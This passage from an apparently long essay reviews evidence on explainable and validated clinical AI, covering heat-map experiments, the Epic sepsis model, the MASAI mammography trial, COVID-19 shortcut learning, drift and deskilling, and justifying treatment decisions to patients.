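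In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that heat maps helped radiologists look for lung lesions. The radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one lesion. They all saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map, so any benefit could be attributed to the heat map rather than to the AI's score. The group with heat maps did 4.7 percentage points better, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.3.

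The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The set contained so few lesions that finding one more raises balanced accuracy by about seven points, so the gain was equivalent to about two extra lesions found for every three radiologists. Finding an extra lesion could matter a great deal to a patient with early lung cancer.

However, the researchers didn't tell either group how accurate the AI was. It found five of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised false alarms on three of the other 43. A radiologist who knew this would have had good reason to search carefully even when the AI reported nothing. Someone who thinks tested reliability is enough to justify trust would want radiologists to have those figures, so the experiment compared heat maps with black-box advice that lacked information a well-run hospital would provide. It doesn't show how much the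 maps would help radiologists who knew the AI's record.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data. On average, the participants' estimates were off by 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with explanations. The further improvement with explanations wasn't statistically significant, and some of it might have come from practice.

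Participants varied widely around the average. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Confidence rose slightly with explanations, but trust and reliance on the model did not change significantly.

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a participant relied on the model's estimate when it was better than her own, or didn't rely on it when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. In both stages the participants would have done better by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. They weren't trained to judge fetal age by eye, so copying might have been sensible, but they didn't do it consistently even with explanations.

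Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. In the ultrasound experiment, age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used them to decide which sonographers should see explanations.

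Doctors may also ignore the advice, and an explanation can't correct their response to advice that doesn't influence them. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions and heat maps while treating patients but didn't change their diagnoses. It was the only one of the 51 studies in the review to test explanations in real time on a working ward.

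### Bad explanations of good advice

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included replacing an AI's explanations with faulty ones. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, and a panel of specialists supplied the reference doses. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 when they also saw which factors had influenced the dose. The improvement from explanations alone was not significant, though confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

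For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that the factors no longer matched their supposed effects. The AI's dose recommendations were of the same kind as before. AI assistance helped less and in some cases did harm, especially among junior doctors.

The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so this result doesn't prove that doctors believe whatever an explanation says. A doctor who sees an absurd reason for a good dose may well lose confidence in the dose. That would be a sensible reaction, and the one that people who require explanations want, but it would hurt the patient if it led the doctor to reject a good recommendation. A hospital that adds unreliable explanations to a reliable AI may therefore make its doctors worse at using it, even if they all read the explanations carefully. With eight clinicians and ten cases,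 the experiment can only raise this possibility.

Another kind of explanation shows what an AI concluded from each type of data it used. For example, a medical system can report separate conclusions from a scan and a patient's notes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this approach on 240 adults in Germany and Austria, who were not clinicians. They judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that used photographs and technical details. Participants who saw a separate verdict for each followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, versus 69.8% without them) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%).

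The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what people did.

The participants' response was understandable, because agreement between two sources is usually evidence, and nobody had told them that it wasn't here. Doctors might also handle a conflict between a scan and a blood test better than car shoppers handle conflicting information. But a clinical system could create the same false reassurance if both conclusions depended on one mistake, as could a language model that repeated the guess in a referral letter.

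### What the reviews add up to

Reviews of these experiments reach more favourable conclusions about trust than about safety. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 assessed trust or confidence directly, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported improvements. Only six directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where the experimenters had deliberately made its prediction wrong.

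The figure of 23 out of 34 doesn't show what explanations contribute, because the review accepted comparisons of explained AI with no AI, as well as with unexplained AI. The review even gives the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, although explanations added almost nothing to that rise.

Most of the studies were also small, with 33 of the 51 including ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, so the ratings partly reflect study size.

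In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen tested whether explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Small benefits are hard to detect even with 30 participants, so explanations may have helped slightly in some of the six studies that found no effect. Even so, the results are too mixed to assume that explanations will help in a new hospital.

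When Jackson and colleagues analysed right and wrong advice separately, three studies suggested that explanations had made wrong advice more persuasive. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or understanding of the AI, as a hospital would hope. These opposite effects help explain why averages are often close to zero, since the same explanation may help one doctor avoid a mistake and lead another to make it.

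AI assistance helps people more reliably than adding explanations does. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people assisted by AI, but it found that explainability had both good and bad effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations brought no further improvement.

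### Who can use an explanation

Expertise accounts for some of the variation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI for diagnosing skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Participants saw different kinds of support. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists these as a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, heat maps and explanations written by a language model.

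The written explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Xu's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, puts the improvement from correct advice at about 13%, the largest for any kind of support. Experienced primary care doctors, by contrast, benefited whether or not the AI was right. Perhaps they could use an accurate description of a rash even when they disagreed with the diagnosis that followed. According to the article, the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

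A dermatologist can check a claim about a lesion's border much more easily than a lay person. She also has less to gain from good advice, because she would more often be right without it. These differences would explain why the junior doctors in the insulin study benefited most from sound explanations and suffered most from faulty ones. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues with a compatible result. Doctors who weren't specialists in the task could benefit from explanations, while specialists did not improve significantly.

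But experts also follow bad advice. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had an average of 13.6 years' experience and followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts who found explanations useful performed worse. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. Studies defined "expert" differently, from having a specialist qualification to being further along in training, so inconsistent results are unsurprising.

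Whether explanations help also depends on the task. When a heat map points to a lung lesion, a radiologist can often check it, much as people could check the path in Fok and Weld's maze. This may be why the radiologists in Senoner's study gained from heat maps. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to decide what had caused respiratory failure. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lungs, so a heat map that highlights a cloudy area doesn't show which of them is the cause.

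The biased model complicates this account because clinicians did poorly with it even though its maps were easy to check in principle, since they pointed at bones when the question was about lungs. A doctor has to know how to read a heat map before she can use it to catch an error. Ud Din and colleagues report that 27 ophthalmologists who assessed six types of output often misjudged how well they understood them.

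Longer explanations do not reliably help. In a study of 28 clinicians using an AI for breast cancer, also covered in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, but had no effect on trust. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may learn more from a single finding she can verify than from a full account of the model's reasons.

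### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias may have more to do with when doctors see advice than with how well it is explained. A dermatologist who reads "malignant, 0.81" before she looks at the lesion may notice the features that fit that label and overlook the others. One remedy is to make her record her own diagnosis first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, unless the design forced them to deliberate.

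Some evidence from medicine supports this. In the dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues found that both doctors and lay people did worse when they saw the AI's suggestion first and it was wrong. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the only two studies that found explanations improved safety both included a safeguard against easy acceptance. One used "frictional AI", which deliberately makes advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides of a court case.

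Kraft and colleagues tested the timing of AI help with eight sleep specialists, who marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Some had AI help from the start, while others marked a recording themselves and then used the AI to review their work. When the AI was used for review, adding explanations improved the median score for detecting individual awakenings by about 30%. But the researchers scored the specialists against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI. The specialists also took longer, and most preferred to have help from the start.

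Other evidence, however, favors showing clinicians the AI's advice early. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but suggestions that arrived after doctors had formed a hypothesis hardly helped.

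These findings are easier to reconcile if the AI is usually right. Doctors who see its advice early will rely on it more, which raises their average accuracy but also makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes. If they make their own diagnosis first, they will catch more of those mistakes but sometimes stick to a wrong diagnosis. Which order is better then depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor, and on which errors do most harm. In urgent cases, the extra time needed to make a diagnosis first may be the deciding factor. Doctors who have to enter a diagnosis for every routine scan before seeing the AI's advice may soon start entering the first one they think of.

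Recording a first diagnosis also preserves an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced, whether or not it makes the doctor more careful. Agreement between the two is therefore better evidence that the diagnosis is correct than it would be if the doctor had seen the AI's label first. The hospital can also count how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the label and how often they correct a wrong one. None of this requires the AI to explain its output.

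## Whether measured reliability lasts in practice

If clinicians can't count on explanations to expose an AI's errors, they depend more on its measured reliability. Someone has to have tested the AI, and the results have to hold in another hospital, a year later, and for patients who differ from those in the test.

### Four kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence about clinical AI comes from retrospective test sets. Developers set aside some old cases, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the ones they set aside. If a skin classifier gets 95% of them right, a dermatologist can reasonably expect it to do about as well on other photographs from the same clinics and years. She has little reason yet to expect the same accuracy at her own clinic, where the cameras and patients are different.

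External validation tests a model on data from hospitals that had no part in its development. A good result at a second hospital makes it less likely that the model depends on something specific to the first. If the model does well at ten hospitals, including a few like the dermatologist's own, she has a reason to expect similar accuracy at hers. But if the data are old records, nobody acted on the model's outputs, so she doesn't know what would have happened if doctors had seen them.

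In a prospective study, the model runs on new patients as they arrive. A hospital may first record its outputs without showing them to staff, to learn how well it works when data are late or missing. The dermatologist then has reason to believe that the accuracy figures apply to daily work, but she still can't conclude that patients benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) mentions two non-randomised studies of AI in mammography that found increases of 17% and 18% in cancer detection. Differences between the women or the radiologists might explain some of that gain.

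A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning patients to AI-supported care at random. If the trial shows better outcomes of a kind that matters to patients, a clinician may believe that using the system as it was used in the trial helps similar patients. A new version of the software, or a different way of using it, may need new evidence.

Few authorised devices have evidence from prospective or randomised studies. In 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues published a survey of 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list. They found that 505 (56%) had a reported clinical performance study, while for another 218 (24%) it was explicitly stated that no such study had been done. Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study and 12 a randomised one. Fewer than a third had separate results for men and women. Some companies will have published better studies elsewhere or later, but Lunde found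 that evaluations of patient outcomes are very rare.

The view that tested reliability is enough to justify trust implies that doctors should not trust many devices now on sale until someone has tested them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

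Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of these patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics promptly.

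The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between the figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh's team ignored scores that came after doctors had acted. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the score rises at 12:15, the model looks accurate but may only have detected the doctor's suspicion. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a different definition of sepsis, one less meaningful to hospitals and patients.

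*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Epic's model as a form of logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. This well-known failure therefore didn't involve a black box in the sense used here. Doctors could have followed the model if Epic had published it, and they might have objected that antibiotic orders were among its inputs. The case is a good argument against secrecy, and it also shows that a simple model can be unreliable.

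Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines the outputs of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to follow, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used in training. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using data from the period just after each had installed it. They compared its performance at whatever score would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

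| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model did better than the old one at every site. Epic had changed several things at once, so this doesn't prove that a more complex model was needed, but a hospital would have been wrong to keep the old version just because it was simpler. The results also agreed fairly well with Epic's own, unlike those for its earlier models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis of 22 outside tests of the company's tools, in which average accuracy was consistently lower than Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of these tests were of first-generation models.

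The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another's results. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

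Even a local test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently in three hospitals around Boston, without tuning it. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

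A doctor who gets an alert wants to know whether sepsis is likely to follow soon, and she doesn't know whether the alert falls in the last eight hours before it. When Tuttle and colleagues scored the predictions hour by hour on whether sepsis followed soon, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. In a similar analysis, Wong and colleagues got higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85, for sepsis within 12 hours, perhaps partly because their hospitals had tuned the model.

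The two studies also give reasons for and against silencing some of these alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient after the first, and found that doing so for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. In Boston, the same rule lowered the AUC to 0.53. A false alarm in the morning can silence the alert that would have come just before the patient became septic. A hospital therefore has to test the model together with the rules for showing its alerts.

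### The MASAI trial

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography, may be the largest success so far. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of an AI system called Transpara.

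Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening had a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots and rated each from 1 to 98, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on. The researchers told the radiologists to do this only after reading the images themselves.

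In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 29%. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings and raised only seven more false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial's main question was how many cancers screening had missed. Researchers estimated this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

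Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases" with AI support, 82 compared with 93. But the difference could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure. That is valuable because AI support saves nearly half of the readings.

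It is also somewhat uncertain how much good the extra detection did. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, when they would have been larger. Some might never have caused harm, but detecting them still raised the measured sensitivity. This is less worrying because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

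Explanations played at most a small part in the trial. Like a heat map, the marks showed radiologists where to look but not what made the AI flag that area. The trial also had no group in which radiologists used the AI without marks, so how much the marks contributed is unknown.

The risk score was closer to what defenders of tested reliability recommend. Hernström and colleagues hoped it would create a "beneficial bias" by telling radiologists how common cancer was among the images they were reading. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is rare in a batch, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is more common. But the radiologists didn't simply obey the score. The researchers had told them to recall every woman in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

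A radiologist at the trial's reading centre therefore has reason to believe that this version of Transpara, used this way, improves detection without more false alarms. The trial doesn't show that the software can rule out cancer by itself, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Other hospitals have reason to be more cautious, since all the images came from one make of machine and were read by one group of 16 radiologists. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, adding AI to one radiologist's reading raised detection by only 4% to 5% compared with double reading. Those studies used different procedures, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this, or different software, may explain the smaller gains.

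### How COVID-19 models learned to recognise the wrong things

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. In 2020, several teams reported that AI could recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to find out what such models had learned.

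Like the earlier teams, DeGrave and colleagues took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from websites and the figures in scientific papers, while more than 112,000 images of patients without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Because an image's source matched its diagnosis, a model could do well by recognising the source from details such as the style of the lettering.

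Models trained on two image collections did very well on new images from those collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did badly elsewhere.

After external testing revealed a problem, the researchers used explanation methods to find out what it was. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the corners of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a network to make COVID-negative X-rays look like COVID-positive ones. The network made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but it often changed the letters and the edges of the image too.

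DeGrave and colleagues then tested these explanations by swapping the letters between two images, one with COVID-19 and one without. For the image without COVID-19, the model's odds for the disease rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

External testing alone would not have revealed every shortcut, because some work in more than one hospital. If COVID-19 is more common among men than women at both hospitals, a model that recognises men's chests will do better than chance at both, even if it has learned nothing about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex in either set of images, and that differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. If the second hospital had used the same lettering,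 the models might have passed the external test.

This is the best case for explanations as evidence about reliability, although Ferrario and Loi argue that tests can establish reliability without them. The explanations revealed a weakness that a good score at a second hospital could have hidden, and the researchers learned from them which further tests to run.

The people using the explanations were auditors, though, and they had advantages that a doctor treating a patient lacks. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, warned that an AI may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). The researchers also suspected shortcuts from the start because they knew where the images came from. Heat maps worked best for Adebayo and colleagues when they knew which clue to look for.

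Saliency maps can be hard to interpret without a follow-up experiment. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), they highlighted the lower lungs, where doctors expect to see the disease, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the image. The model might have been using shortcuts, but the maps don't show how many of its diagnoses depended on them.

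DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence better supports requiring an audit before use than showing every doctor a heat map. It also supports their simpler recommendation to publish where training images came from, because anyone who knew that the images of sick and healthy patients came from different collections could have predicted the problem without an explanation method.

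### Keeping a justified belief up to date

A model that passes all these tests may become less accurate later, which researchers call drift. This can happen when the hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change. Doctors may also act differently because of the model, and the drift this causes is especially hard to measure.

Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent 15 cases. An auditor will then count only 15 correct alerts and may conclude that the model is getting worse, even though it helped prevent the other 15 cases. An audit can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may lead a doctor to order both. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the four health systems installed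 the new version, so the effect was probably small there, but Wong and colleagues say that the general problem has no standard solution.

A decline in a classifier's accuracy can also be hard to detect when a clinic sees few cases. Suppose a clinic sees 60 skin cancers a month and its classifier's sensitivity falls from 94% to 88%, so that the average number of missed cancers rises from 3.6 a month to 7.2. If the clinic investigates any month with seven or more misses, it will fail to notice the decline in about four months out of ten. It will also investigate about one month in 15 when nothing has changed. And it can count a missed cancer only after someone has found it, which may take a year or more. Hospitals that pool their results will detect a general decline sooner, but they may overlook a problem with one hospital's camera.

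Overall figures can hide poor results in particular groups, even without drift. In the Boston study, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At the same alert threshold, it caught only 19 of the 54 cases in the younger group, and it flagged about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis. Its performance was similar for men and women and differed little between racial groups. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. The MASAI researchers couldn't check this for race because Swedish clinics don't routinely record it.

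Epic's sepsis model seems to be least accurate in hospitals with many very sick patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with the second version, which did worse at the two specialist academic centres. A doctor on a cancer ward should therefore be cautious about relying on an accuracy figure that comes mostly from emergency department patients who went home.

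As a safeguard, a system can abstain, leaving some cases to a clinician. It can select those cases using uncertainty estimates, like those that sent some lesions to the dermatologist, or a simple rule. For example, Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much.

Abstention makes the remaining answers more accurate, so a hospital also needs to know how many cases it leaves out. Epic's rule excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The alert threshold in the table caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. No early-warning system could have given much notice of sepsis that began within an hour of arrival, but staff need to know that these patients won't get an alert.

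Uncertainty estimates protect less well against shortcuts, because a COVID-19 model that responds strongly to the lettering on an X-ray may give wrong answers with extremely high confidence.

### Whether doctors keep the skills to check

These safeguards depend on people who can do the work without AI. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, and radiologists read them in the usual way. They could do this because they had years of experience reading without AI, which future radiologists may not have.

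A colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provides some evidence that even experienced doctors can lose skill. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

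This was an observational study, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the decline. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because AI may have helped doctors find more in the examinations where they used it. Doctors could also get better at working with AI even as they get worse without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's radiologists improved in this way during the trial, which may be why the increase in detection was 20% in the first report and 29% in the second.

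A loss of diagnostic skill would weaken the argument that clinicians can safely rely on AI because they will catch its mistakes. Suppose an AI misjudges 100 of every 1,000 lesions, and a dermatologist at first corrects 30 of those errors. If she gets out of practice and corrects only 15, her patients are exposed to 15 more errors, although the AI's measured accuracy hasn't changed. An explanation that points to an irregular border won't help her if she can no longer tell whether the border is irregular.

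A hospital could ask doctors to handle some cases without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether their skills were declining. But the better the AI is, the more those patients lose so that doctors can stay able to check it. Doctors could avoid this by practising on old cases with known diagnoses. This is fairly easy with mammograms or skin photographs, but much harder with colonoscopy, where finding an adenoma also depends on how the doctor moves the camera.

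## What patients and the law may demand

A clinician might owe her patient an explanation even if it gave neither of them a better reason to believe the AI's output. Suppose a classifier labels a spot on an 85-year-old man's nose as a slow-growing skin cancer, and his dermatologist advises him to have it cut out. When he asks her why, he may want to know how the classifier chose that label, why the spot is probably cancer, or why he should have an operation on his face at his age.

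A faithful heat map might help the patient understand something about the score. The classifier's test results and how the spot looks are evidence about whether the spot is cancer. To answer him about the operation, the dermatologist also has to find out what he cares about, such as whether he would mind a scar more than the risk that the cancer will grow.

Patients often consent to treatment without knowing how a diagnosis works. Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors reach some diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives, and cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They think a black-box diagnosis is no greater obstacle to informed consent than these cases are. The comparison isn't perfect, because a doctor who has ruled out five diseases can say which tests ruled them out. But it counts against the claim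 that patients can't consent unless they know how a computer produced their diagnosis.

### Justifying a treatment to the patient

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy. It is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy and can't tell her why the algorithm's recommendation differs. But the algorithm gets better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement, so he recommends palliative care.

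Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the AI may be reliable about the facts, but object that nobody has shown Alice that its recommendation suits her. What benefits a patient depends on her priorities. Six more months of life with severe side effects may be worthwhile for someone awaiting a birth, but not for someone who has settled his affairs. Respect for autonomy also requires that a patient can see for herself why a treatment fits her values.

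They support the claim about autonomy with another case. A doctor chooses a treatment without discussing it and tells his patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years." He is right about what suits her, and she has good evidence of that, but he has still made a decision that was hers to make. If that is right, doctors owe patients more than a justified belief that the treatment is the right one.

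Some patients would rather let a doctor who knows them well decide, and respecting their autonomy would mean allowing that. The case therefore supports a duty to offer reasons, which patients may decline to hear.

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall has proposed giving the algorithm each patient's preferences so that its recommendations reflect them. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that a questionnaire long enough to cover everything would be impractical, while a short one would miss things such as an upcoming birth. Preferences also change. A woman who doesn't want six more months of suffering may change her mind when she hears that her daughter is pregnant. Language models can now ask patients about their priorities in conversation, which weakens the practical objection, but patients would still need to see why a recommendation suited them.

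Explaining how an algorithm reached a recommendation wouldn't necessarily show a patient whether it is right for them. In the badminton case, a faithful explanation told Hal which fact about him had influenced the algorithm, but not whether palliative care was right for him. He might even reject good advice because the explanation looked silly. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for justifying a decision to a patient. The patient needs sound reasoning that leads from the medical facts and their own values to the recommendation, whether or not the algorithm followed it.

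Their "justifiable AI" would use a second system to write such reasoning. For Alice, the reasoning might be that chemotherapy isn't the best option because it would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob would check the medical claims. Alice could then answer that six months is exactly what she wants, and they would choose chemotherapy.

### Motivating and normative reasons

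*Justifiability and AI*, by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu, applies a similar idea to decisions that affect many people. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. For example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

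Babic and colleagues think that post hoc explanations are supposed to give motivating reasons but don't, and that people affected by a decision mostly need normative reasons. In their main example, an algorithm ranks patients waiting for a kidney, and one patient, Tom, wants to know why he is so low on the list. LIME could give him a straight-line approximation of the algorithm near his case. They say this is neither the algorithm's real reason nor a moral argument for his position.

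To justify Tom's position, someone would have to compare him with the other patients on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many good years it would give them. The hospital might also hold that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

Suppose the list has 50 White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The algorithm ranks every White patient ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking, and a chart of the algorithm's inputs would not make it fairer.

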